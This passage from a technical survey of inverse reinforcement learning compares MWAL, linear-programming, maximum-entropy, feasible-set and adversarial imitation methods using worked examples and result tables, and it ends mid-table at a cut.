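With k features, MWAL needs O(ln k) rounds, while Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires O(k ln k). The extra factor of k arises because the projection method's bound depends on the square of the polytope's Euclidean diameter, which can grow as √k. MWAL uses the gain on each feature separately, and the range of a single gain doesn't depend on k. Its bound depends on k only through the logarithm of the initial total weight, which is k.

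Zahavy and colleagues trace the improvement to mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that use a distance measure suited to the set they search. Multiplicative weights is the member of this family for non-negative weights that sum to 1. The logarithm in Abbeel and Ng's count is unnecessary, and without it their count grows with k, compared with ln k for multiplicative weights.

For moderate numbers of features, the constants matter more. With fifteen features, a rescaled tolerance of 0.1 and an exactly known μE, MWAL needs about 1,200 rounds according to the printed theorem, or 19,500 when the constant is corrected by the extra factor of 16. The projection method needs 1,500 by its sharper bound. With the corrected constant, MWAL has the better bound only above about 440 features. Both bounds grow as 1/ε², and Zahavy and colleagues note that methods of MWAL's type can't improve on this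 rate, but methods with away steps can.

The bound on the number of demonstrations also lacks the factor k, but Syed and Schapire didn't claim this as an advantage, because they believed the same analysis would apply to the projection method.

### Fast, bad and absent experts

Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms on a simulated three-lane highway with three features. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise. The off-road feature is 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise. The speed feature is ½, ¾ or 1 for slow, medium or fast. One expert drives fast and doesn't care about collisions. The other drives slowly and tries to hit cars and leave the road.

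| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both experts, including their faults. MWAL matched the fast expert's speed with fewer than half as many collisions. Syed explains that MWAL couldn't slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, because the true reward might depend on speed alone.

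The theorem doesn't predict the improvement on the fast expert. No policy can beat that expert on speed, so the value of the game is zero, and copying the expert would also have solved the game. MWAL did better because its weight on collisions never reaches zero, so the planner chooses policies with fewer collisions when speed is equal.

The last row covers the case without demonstrations, where MWAL sets μE to zero and maximises the apprentice's own value under the worst weights. In the three-policy example, this means choosing B and C equally often, for a value of 0.5 under every allowed reward. On the highway, MWAL's policy drove as fast as it could without risking a collision. Syed and Schapire call this the best policy for the worst-case reward, but driving slowly and carefully has the same worst-case value. Under either policy, the adversary puts all the weight on collisions, and the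 apprentice gets ½ per step.

The no-expert policy also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose the designer adds ½ to the collision and off-road features, making them 1 normally and ½ when the car collides or leaves the road. This has no effect with an expert, because the constant cancels. Without an expert, careful driving at medium speed now guarantees ¾ per step, the value of its speed feature. Fast driving on the road guarantees more than that if the car is in contact with others less than half the time, so the apprentice would speed up and accept some crashes.

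### Are the signs known?

MWAL's policies are better than the experts' only if the designer has chosen the correct signs for the reward weights. Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver wanted to hit cars, so an apprentice that avoided them would have failed by that driver's standard. Syed and Schapire's experiment can't test whether the signs are correct, because they chose the signs and then judged the driving by them.

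A wrong sign can turn the guaranteed gain into a loss. If the true weights in the three-policy example are (−1, 0), the expert with (0.2, 0.3) earns −0.2 per step, as feature matching would, while the apprentice with (0.45, 0.55) earns −0.45. The sign is easy to choose for collisions, but some quantities have no fixed sign. A longer following distance makes driving safer up to a point, after which it mostly holds up traffic. The designer could split the distance into ranges with one indicator each, but these indicators add up to 1, so the apprentice has to match the expert on them.

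Correct signs give some protection against badly chosen units. Neu and Szepesvári objected that a small shortfall on one feature can greatly reduce the apprentice's true value if that feature's true weight is large. If v* is greater than ε, MWAL's guarantee leaves no shortfall on any feature, so the apprentice beats the expert under non-negative weights of any size. The units still affect which policy MWAL chooses. Doubling feature 1 in the example changes the solution from (0.45, 0.55) to about (0.37, 0.63) in the original units, which still beats the expert on both features.

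### Is the worst case too cautious?

Planning for the worst reward may also be too cautious. Syed describes the no-expert policy as "maximally conservative". If the true weights in the example are (0.1, 0.9), the expert earns 0.29 per step, the apprentice 0.54 and always-C 0.9. The apprentice gives up 0.36 per step to avoid the risk of earning 0.2 less than the expert, which would happen to always-C if only feature 1 mattered. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely that reward is, and the game doesn't assign probabilities to rewards.

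Syed and Schapire argue that preparing for the worst is appropriate because the weights are unknown. This is reasonable when there is no other information, but the demonstration is evidence about the weights. The game uses the demonstration only as a score to beat, and the adversary may choose weights that make the expert's behaviour absurd.

Planning for the worst-case reward also doesn't always produce cautious behaviour. The fast expert's apprentice had a collision every two seconds because its policy had to do well even if only speed mattered, though few people would believe that a real driver cares only about speed. A designer can rule out such rewards by setting a high enough minimum weight for collisions, which keeps the set of weights convex.

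### One linear program

Syed and colleagues found that a single linear program can solve the whole game. Their method, LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning), searches over occupancy measures x(s,a) instead of listing policies:

maximise B

subject to B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s) x(s,a) − μE,ᵢ for every feature i,

where the sum runs over states and actions, and x must also satisfy the linear equations that define occupancy measures. The largest possible B is v*. LPAL then converts x into one stochastic policy, so it needs no mixture.

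Syed timed both methods on gridworlds divided into regions, with one feature per region. The table shows how many seconds each method took, averaged over ten trials, to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's value.

| Grid | Features | MWAL | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 11 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 589 |

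On the 48 × 48 grid, MWAL took 38 times as long with 36 times as many features. The theorem's ln k factor applies only to the number of rounds, and each round also has to compute k feature expectations. A variant called MWAL-Dual gets them all from one occupancy measure, and its time rose only from 792 to 1,128 seconds. It is slow because it calls a linear-program solver in every round.

LPAL needs the full table of transition probabilities, and it learned less from suboptimal experts. Syed tested three drivers, each of whom was as good as possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. These are the average values over 10,000 random weight vectors:

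| Expert's strength | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Random weights that sum to 1 couldn't give an average above 6.7 with these features, so Syed seems to have used larger weights. The comparison between the methods still holds, because each row uses the same kind of reward for all its policies.

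No policy can beat these experts on their strongest feature, so the game has value zero and can have many solutions. LPAL returns whichever one the solver reaches first. In the three-policy example with only feature 1 negated, that could be (0.2, 0.3), which is no better than the expert. MWAL approaches (0.2, 0.8) because its planner never picks A, which has a lower reward than C whenever feature 2 has any weight.

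Syed suggests a similar explanation. Under some conditions, multiplicative weights finds a lexicographically optimal solution, which maximises the smallest gain, then the second smallest, and so on. A second linear program could give LPAL much of this advantage by holding the smallest gain at v* and maximising the sum of all the gains.

### Learning while acting

MWAL and LPAL both assume known transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketched a way to drop this assumption by estimating the transitions that the expert uses often and treating every other action as leading to a dead state. The number of demonstrations required grows with the cube of the number of states.

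Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, instead let the apprentice learn the transitions while it acts. (Their introduction credits the projection method to Syed, Bowling and Schapire and MWAL to Abbeel and Ng, which is the wrong way round, but their background section has it right.) They use costs in place of rewards and make two small updates after each episode:

- The apprentice raises the probability of actions with a low estimated long-run cost and lowers that of the others. A bonus makes rarely tried actions look cheaper, so that the apprentice explores.
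- The adversary raises the cost of state–action pairs that the apprentice visits more often than the expert and lowers the cost of those it visits less often, keeping all costs between 0 and 1.

Neither update solves an MDP, which is the most expensive step in the earlier methods. Shani and colleagues measure performance by regret, the apprentice's total excess cost over the expert under the worst fixed cost function. With |S| states, |A| actions, K episodes of H steps and N expert trajectories, the regret is at most of order

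√(H⁴|S|²|A|K) + K√(H³|S||A|/N),

ignoring logarithms. Per episode, the first term shrinks as the apprentice practises. The second doesn't, because practice can't make up for having too few demonstrations.

This theorem allows a separate cost for every state–action pair at every step. Only a policy with the expert's occupancy measure incurs no more cost than the expert under every such assignment, so the apprentice again cannot outperform the expert.

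Shani and colleagues tested the exploration bonus on a small MDP with 400 random seeds, where it consistently lowered regret. They also ran a version for larger problems on simulated robot-control tasks, with ten expert trajectories per task. Linear costs did almost as well as neural-network costs, and both did better than GAIL, a method that trains a neural network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. This suggests a linear cost can produce good behaviour even when the true cost isn't linear.

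### Many correct answers

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a similar method for fine-tuning language models on examples of good answers. They learned of Syed and Schapire's work while preparing their paper. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, which trains the model to copy the expert's distribution over answers. But a mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach or wording, and a user needs only one, so copying the distribution is harder than the task requires.

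Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the true reward belongs to a known finite set of candidates. Each candidate serves as a feature in Syed and Schapire's game, and the true weight vector puts all its weight on one of them. If the candidates are all the possible settings of a reward model with d parameters of 32 bits each, k can be as large as 2³²ᵈ. A bound proportional to k would be useless here, but ln k is only proportional to d.

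In the simplest case, answers are either right or wrong and the demonstrations are always right. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and for each question the learner does the following:

1. Give the answer that has the largest total weight of candidates accepting it.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer and set the weight of every candidate that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.

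The learner makes at most log₂ k mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its own answer was right. Its answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the candidates under which only the learner's answer is correct weigh at least as much as those under which only the demonstration is correct. Removing the first group therefore subtracts at least as much weight as doubling the second adds, and the total never rises above k. The demonstration is always correct under the true reward, so the true reward is never removed. Its weight doubles with every mistake and cannot exceed k, which gives the bound.

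A second version handles graded rewards and imperfect experts. When the demonstrations are optimal, the expected shortfall on new questions is at most of order (ln k)/m after m examples. Adapting Syed and Schapire's analysis gives a bound of order √((ln k)/m), which takes four times as many examples to halve, instead of twice as many.

Joshi and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood can fail in this setting. Suppose every question can be answered 0 or 1, one candidate reward accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first is the true reward, every demonstrated answer is 0, which fits both candidates. A policy that answers 0 on the questions it has seen and 1 on all others maximizes the likelihood but is wrong on every new question. The voting method always answers 0, because both candidates accept it. The example depends on a policy class flexible enough to treat new questions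 differently from old ones, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning fails in this way.

The paper contains no experiments with language models. A direct implementation would store one weight for each of the 2³²ᵈ candidates, which is impossible for any realistic reward model. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate the method and which set of candidate rewards to use.

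## What the demonstrations leave undetermined

Demonstrations can leave both the reward and the policy undetermined, because many rewards can make the same policy optimal and many policies can have the same feature expectations.

In the three-policy example, an expert who always picks C is optimal whenever w₂ ≥ 0, which makes C at least as good as A, and w₂ ≥ w₁, which makes C at least as good as B. These weights cover 135 of the 360 degrees of possible directions and include (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1). Watching the expert for longer doesn't rule out any of the weights in this range.

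Different policies can have the same feature expectations. Suppose there is also an action D with features (0.5, 0.5). An expert with μE = (0.5, 0.5) might always pick D, pick B and C equally often, or pick D some of the time and split the rest equally between B and C. These policies have the same value under every linear reward, but they may differ in ways the features don't capture. For example, B and C could steer left and right around an obstacle, while D drives straight into it.

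Demonstrations constrain the reward least when the expert's feature expectations are at a corner of the polytope. Always-C is at a corner, and no other mix of actions has the same feature expectations. An expert on the edge between B and C is optimal only if w₁ = w₂ ≥ 0, but when D is available, many policies match its feature expectations. The expert with μE = (0.2, 0.3) is inside the triangle and is optimal only if w = 0.

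In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues raised both ambiguities as objections to Abbeel and Ng's approach. The ambiguities matter when someone wants to know the reward or use it in another environment, but not when the learner only has to equal the expert's value in the same environment and the true reward is linear in the features.

### Does max-margin search recover the reward?

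Abbeel and Ng don't claim that their algorithm recovers the expert's true reward function. The search stops when the margin falls to a small tolerance, and the expert's behavior may not even be optimal under the weights found at that point.

Suppose the expert always picks C and the search starts from always-A. The first weights are (0, 1), and the planner finds always-C. The list now contains the expert's policy, so the largest possible margin is zero, and every w with w₂ ≥ 0 reaches it. Since the search never compared the expert with B, the solver may return (0.8, 0.4), under which B is better than C. Keeping the last weights that had a positive margin would give (0, 1), which works here. But it fails for the expert in the worked run, who splits time equally between B and C and isn't optimal under (0, 1).

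*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a related criticism of a later extension of the search. The SVM labels all the planner's policies as bad, even when they have come to resemble the expert's.

This is awkward because a major reason to learn a reward is to reuse it. Abbeel and Ng start from the view that a reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but their guarantee covers only the environment in which the search ran. If the expert always picks C and C then becomes unavailable, a planner will choose A under (−1, 1), B under (0.9, 1), and either one under (0, 1).

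### Maximum entropy as the rival rule

Ziebart and colleagues keep feature matching but add a rule for choosing among the distributions that achieve it. They pick the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits least to any particular path. Let p(ζ) be the probability of path ζ and f(ζ) the sum of the features along it. The problem, which Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out in full, is to

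maximise −Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ)

subject to Σ p(ζ) f(ζ) = μE and Σ p(ζ) = 1.

To solve it, attach a vector of multipliers w to the first constraint and a multiplier ν to the second. This gives

−Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ) + w · (Σ p(ζ) f(ζ) − μE) + ν(Σ p(ζ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(ζ) to zero gives

−log p(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + ν = 0,

and therefore

p(ζ) = e^(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ e^(w · f(ζ)).

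Among the distributions over paths that match the demonstrated feature expectations, only one has the highest entropy, because entropy is strictly concave. The Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints act as reward weights. Under this distribution, paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

One can find w by maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrations, w · μE − log Z(w). The gradient of this objective is μE minus the model's feature expectations, so it is zero exactly when the two match. The weights that maximise the likelihood therefore also give the maximum-entropy distribution among those that match μE.

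Take a single choice among A, B and C, and an expert with μE = (0.2, 0.3). The only probabilities that match are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A has a reward of zero, so

w₁ = log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 and w₂ = log(0.3/0.5) = −0.511.

With D available and μE = (0.5, 0.5), the rule gives B, C and D a probability of ⅓ each, which settles the policy ambiguity. But no finite weights can give A its required probability of zero, so w₁ and w₂ grow together without limit.

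The derivation assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, which makes the modelled agent favour risky actions. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 1 and another earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The approximation weights each action by its average e^reward, which is 2.72 for the first and 4.19 for the second, so the agent chooses the second 61% of the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a later version that counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, under which the two actions are equally likely.

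### Three answers for one expert

For the expert with μE = (0.2, 0.3), the methods give these results:

| Method | Weights | Shares of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin search | (0, 0) | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| Syed and Schapire's game | (0.5, 0.5) | 0%, 45%, 55% |
| Maximum entropy | (−0.916, −0.511) | 50%, 20%, 30% |

The three methods lead to different conclusions about the reward when the expert picks A half the time. Maximum entropy assumes that the expert picks better actions more often, so A must be the best action and both features must have negative weights. The max-margin method requires a reward under which the expert does at least as well as every other policy, and only the zero reward meets that condition. The game assumes that both features are good, which makes A a waste of time. Its weights are the adversary's worst-case choice and are not intended as an estimate of what the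 expert wants.

The demonstrations cannot determine this. If the true weights are (1, 1) and the expert is slow to act, maximum entropy gets both signs wrong. If the expert likes A and picks B and C by mistake, the game produces an apprentice that avoids A, the only thing the expert wanted.

An ordinary planner given the maximum entropy weights in the last row always picks A. If the true weights were (1, 1), it would earn nothing, while the expert earns 0.5 per step. The guarantee of matching the expert's performance applies to the stochastic policy that the model describes, not to a planner that maximises the learned reward.

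### The margin's bias and entropy's assumptions

Arora and colleagues say that the max-margin approach biases the learned reward, but they don't explain how. The best argument for this claim is that wide margins favour clear-cut preferences and that the learned reward depends on the units of the features. Maximum entropy avoids the problem with units. If the designer records a feature in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, so every path keeps the same reward.

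However, maximum entropy depends on how the designer counts the alternatives. Suppose the designer lists A twice, perhaps because the car has two ways of doing nothing. Each copy then has a probability of 0.25, and the weights become

w₁ = log(0.2/0.25) = −0.223 and w₂ = log(0.3/0.25) = 0.182.

The expert's behavior is the same, but the learned weight on feature 2 has changed from negative to positive. The max-margin search avoids this problem because duplicating an action doesn't change the polytope of feature expectations.

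Ziebart and colleagues noticed a related fault in models that assign probabilities one action at a time. They describe three equally good routes, one on its own branch and two that share a branch before splitting. Choosing action by action gives these routes probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, whereas their model gives each a third. Their model's probabilities don't depend on where the roads fork, but they still depend on the number of routes.

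Maximum entropy also assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. If the expert makes no mistakes, maximum entropy with a small penalty on the length of the weight vector favours nearly the same direction as the widest margin, as the logistic loss does. It therefore shares the bias for which max-margin methods are criticized.

The evidence on prediction favours the maximum-entropy method. Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights for 22 road features to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, then predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips.

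| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

About two thirds of the improvement over margin planning also appears in the action-by-action model. Most of the benefit seems to come from allowing for noise, and a smaller part from the entropy principle. The Google Maps comparison suggested the same. But both tests measure how well a model predicts routes, and a model can predict routes well with the wrong reward. I would use maximum entropy to predict what people will do when their choices are noisy, but I wouldn't rely on either rule alone to infer what they want.

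### Keeping the whole set of feasible rewards

An alternative is to keep the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour, which recent papers call the feasible set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study how this set shrinks when none of the demonstrators is optimal. They give each state–action pair its own non-negative reward and require the rewards to sum to 1.

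Let SubOpt(r, d) be the amount by which a policy with occupancy measure d falls short of the best policy under reward r, rescaled by 1−γ. For each demonstrator k, with occupancy measure dₖ, the analyst must specify a bound εₖ on this shortfall. The feasible set is the polytope of rewards r that satisfy SubOpt(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every k.

For example, an optimal demonstrator who always picks C shows only that C's reward is at least as high as A's and B's. If a second demonstrator always picks B and is at most 0.1 worse than optimal, B's reward must be within 0.1 of C's. This rules out the widest-margin answer, rewards of (0, 0, 1) for A, B and C, which no number of optimal demonstrations of C could rule out.

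Kim and colleagues' main theorems assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any of the target rewards. Let d* be the optimal policy's occupancy measure, and let the gap be the largest SubOpt(r, d*) over all feasible r.

- A new demonstrator with bound ε′ strictly shrinks the set if ε′ < α/|Z|. Here |Z| is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the discounted share of time that the new one spends on other pairs.
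- The gap is at most the smallest value of ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε over all weighted averages (d, ε) of the pairs (dₖ, εₖ). The norm adds up the absolute differences.
- The gap is at most δ if, for every reward r̃ with SubOpt(r̃, d*) > δ, there are a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes d* optimal, such that (r̃ − r′) · (d* − dₖ) > 0 and SubOpt(r′, dₖ) lies between εₖ − δ and εₖ.

The third theorem is surprising because it needs no demonstrator close to optimal. In the proof, demonstrator k falls short of d* by more under r̃ than under r′, and so by more than εₖ − δ. Under r̃, d* also falls short of the best policy by more than δ. Demonstrator k's total shortfall therefore exceeds εₖ, so r̃ isn't feasible.

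They also prove that maximum entropy and ranking-based estimators can fail where the set does not. For each estimator there is a constant C > 0 such that, however small the bound in the second theorem is, some dataset leaves SubOpt(r̂, d*) ≥ C for every reward r̂ the estimator can return. The proof uses specially built datasets, so it doesn't show how often this failure happens.

These results depend heavily on the bounds εₖ. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 10% of the time elsewhere, the first theorem requires ε′ below 0.001, and few people could judge a demonstrator's skill that finely. A gap of zero means that d* is optimal under every feasible reward. Even then, one needs a rule for choosing among those rewards, because a constant reward is always feasible and makes every policy optimal.

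### Choosing one reward from the set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing rules into three groups. Some take any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Some choose the policy that does best under the least favourable feasible reward, and some average over the feasible rewards.

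Averaging needs a prior, and a uniform prior over the weights can favor some policies over others. If we draw both weights in the three-policy example uniformly from −1 to 1, always-B and always-C are each optimal with probability ⅜, but always-A with probability only ¼. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such a bias can arise even when every state–action pair has its own reward. They replace the box of allowed rewards with a set that bounds the optimal values and the advantages of actions, and show that each deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards in this set. There are similar sets for two models of noisy experts.

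The average reward then has a simple formula, up to a positive scale and a constant:

- For an optimal, deterministic expert, it is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.
- For an expert who maximises reward plus causal entropy, it is log πE(a|s), where πE(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.
- For an expert whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the actions' optimal values, it is log(πE(a|s) / maxₐ′ πE(a′|s)).

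The two noisy formulas require that the expert reaches every state. For an expert who always picks C, the first formula gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0 and 1, which match the widest-margin rewards. For an expert who picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the third formula gives 0, −0.916 and −0.511, which match the maximum-entropy rewards. The same averaging rule thus produces both answers, depending on how the expert is assumed to choose. In this example, at least, the margin and entropy methods differ mostly in what they assume about the expert and much less in how they pick a reward.

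In the original environment, any policy that is optimal for the average reward is also optimal for the true one, provided that the model of the expert is right. Lazzati and Metelli tested the average reward in a changed environment, a 10 × 10 grid in which the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The learner tended to replay the expert's actions. If the expert had pressed "right" to get somewhere, the average reward favored pressing "right" itself, even though that now moved the agent left.

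Under the worst-case approach, the choice depends on what the reward will be used for. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define a loss for each use and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. They call this smallest loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. Suppose an expert always picks C, the weights lie between −1 and 1, and the learner has to choose between A and B. Since w₁ can still be anything from −1 to 1, the best option is to toss a coin, which has a worst-case loss of ½ per step, the same as with no demonstration. If the learner instead has to imitate the expert where C is available, the same demonstration leaves a worst-case loss of zero.

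If the method must output a reward, the one with the smallest worst-case distance from the true reward may lie outside the feasible set. For instance, if only two candidates remain, that distance is smaller for the reward halfway between them than for either candidate.

### When a learned reward transfers

A reward that explains the expert's behavior perfectly in one environment can fail in another. Suppose we assign a number Φ(s) to each state s and add the expected value of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next state. The added terms cancel along a path, except for −Φ at the start, so the best policy stays the same. But the expectation uses the old transition probabilities. If these change while the rewards stay fixed, the terms no longer cancel and the best policy may change.

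*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the reward to transfer only after fixing its average in each state under a chosen anchor policy. It compares two approaches, one that estimates this reward and then plans in the new environment, and one that solves both problems together. They give the same answer with unlimited data, but when data is limited, errors in solving the old environment's equations affect the first approach in direct proportion. The joint approach cancels this first-order effect, but its answer still depends on the anchor, and more data can't show that the anchor was wrong.

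Observing the expert in a different environment can narrow the range of possible weights. If C is unavailable and the expert picks B over A, then w₁ ≥ 0, and the range shrinks from 135 degrees to 45. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit earlier work with showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward of an expert who maximises reward plus entropy. Their own algorithm first cycles through all the environments, then chooses the one that would give the most information about the reward.

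For linear rewards and an expert of known randomness, they prove that after n rounds of m demonstrations the learned reward's shortfall in every available environment is, up to a constant factor, at most

d⋆ d_U log(nm) log(ηd⋆nm/δ) / (nm),

with probability at least 1−δ. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments reveal between them, d⋆ is a related measure that accounts for noise, and η is larger for less random experts. The result requires that the first phase takes at most half the rounds and that m ≤ ηd⋆H², where H is the length of a demonstration. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase.

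For any other environment P, the bound has two parts:

Õ(d⋆ d_U/(nm)) + O(g⊥(P) B²),

where Õ also hides logarithms and B limits the length of the weight vector. The quantity g⊥(P) measures how strongly the best policy in P depends on directions of the reward that no training environment reveals. More demonstrations in the same environments shrink the first part and leave the second untouched.

An environment where the expert cannot succeed can be the most informative one. In a test with 100 random mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes where every goal was walled off. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward. Without its first phase, the algorithm did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100.

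Villin and colleagues also trained on sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions, then tested on 1,000 new ones. These are the worst shortfalls after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100:

| Training method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling through environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learning a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
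| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Learning a reward did worse than copying the expert's actions when the demonstrations came from only one environment. The features recorded actions as well as states, which may have favoured copying. Even so, the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies held here only after the learner had seen the expert in more than one environment.

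## From fixed features to learned ones

Every guarantee so far assumes that the chosen features can express the expert's reward. In the earlier obstacle example, the expert steers around the obstacle by picking B and C equally often, but a learner that always picks D matches the expert's feature expectations perfectly and drives into the obstacle. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace such failures to the class of allowed rewards. If no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour, a learner can do well under all of them without resembling the expert. Weighted sums of a few features often fail in this way unless the designer has chosen the features very carefully.

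### A larger class of rewards

For any class F of reward functions, define

gap(π) = max over f in F of [V_f(πE) − V_f(π)],

where V_f is the value under reward f. If F contains the true reward, π is worse than the expert by at most this gap. For linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, the gap is ‖μE − μ(π)‖₂, as in feature-expectation matching.

The value of a policy is also the sum of f(s,a) x(s,a) over all states and actions, where x is its occupancy measure. The gap is therefore the maximum of Σ f(s,a)[xE(s,a) − x(s,a)]. If F contains every function between −1 and 1, the maximum sets f to 1 wherever the expert's occupancy is larger and to −1 wherever the learner's is larger. This gives

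gap(π) = Σ |xE(s,a) − x(s,a)|,

which is a distance between two distributions of behaviour. It is zero only if the learner takes every action in every state as often as the expert does. In the obstacle example it is 2 after rescaling, the largest possible value, and the reward that achieves it is 1 on B and C and −1 on D. That reward is a classifier, because its sign tells the expert's actions from the learner's.

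Such a large class causes a different problem. A few recordings of the expert in a large environment miss most states and actions, so the expert's estimated occupancy is zero for those. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would then prevent the learner from ever visiting those states or taking those actions.

They also prove a theorem that covers both extremes. Let c be a cost (a reward with its sign reversed) and ψ(c) a penalty that the designer puts on it. Maximum-entropy IRL with this penalty, followed by reinforcement learning on the resulting cost, gives the policy that minimises

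ψ*(x − xE) − H(π), where ψ*(z) = max over c of [Σ c(s,a) z(s,a) − ψ(c)]

and H is the policy's causal entropy. A constant penalty leads to exact matching. A penalty that is zero for linear costs of limited size and infinite for all others leads to feature-expectation matching. Choosing which rewards to allow thus amounts to choosing how to measure the distance between two behaviours.

### Policy gradients in place of a planner

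A month earlier, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, had kept the linear rewards but removed the planner. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and the objective is the gap itself, with either Abbeel and Ng's weights or those of Syed and Schapire. Each round of the basic version has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its feature expectations μ.
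2. Find the weights with the largest gap. For weights of length at most 1, these are w = (μE − μ)/‖μE − μ‖₂.
3. Change θ slightly in the direction that increases the policy's value under w.

A small step that raises the value under w also reduces the distance to the expert. This follows from the same rule for the slope of a maximum that maximum margin planning uses. A second version limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one step, which keeps noisy gradient estimates from ruining the policy.

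The method guarantees only a local minimum, so Ho and colleagues tested how good these minima are. On 64 × 64 gridworlds, using Syed and Schapire's weights, the basic version reached at least 98% of the performance of LPAL, which finds the global optimum. With 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes, compared with an average of 10 minutes for LPAL. However, Ho and colleagues computed the gradients exactly from a model of the grid, so these results give little evidence of how well the method learns from samples.

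A highway simulation was closer to the intended use. The policy received 610 sensor readings, and the rewards were linear in quadratic features from earlier work. Ho and colleagues say that the driving resembled the human demonstrations qualitatively and quantitatively. This overstates the resemblance for the evasive style, where the policy averaged 110 km/h and the human averaged 150 km/h.

### A classifier as the reward

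Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) replaces the linear reward with a neural network. The network outputs D(s,a), its estimate of the probability that a state–action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The classifier maximises and the policy minimises

E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

where λ sets the weight on entropy. Training alternates between a gradient step for the classifier and a limited policy step that treats −log D as the reward.

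For a fixed policy, the best possible classifier is D = x/(x + xE). Substituting it, with both occupancy measures rescaled to sum to 1, turns the first two terms into

KL(x ‖ m) + KL(xE ‖ m) − log 4, where m = (x + xE)/2

and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q). The two KL terms add up to what Ho and Ermon call the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when x = xE. In the obstacle example the classifier separates D from B and C perfectly, and the divergence is log 4, its maximum.

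Abbeel and Ng's SVM also separates the expert from the learner, but each of its points summarises a whole policy. GAIL's classifier separates individual states and actions, so it can detect differences that no one specified as features.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with copying the expert's actions and with both linear methods of Ho and colleagues. Each demonstration contained about 50 state–action pairs. These are the average scores on four simulated walking and running tasks:

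| Task | Demonstrations | Copying actions | Feature matching | Game form | GAIL | Expert |
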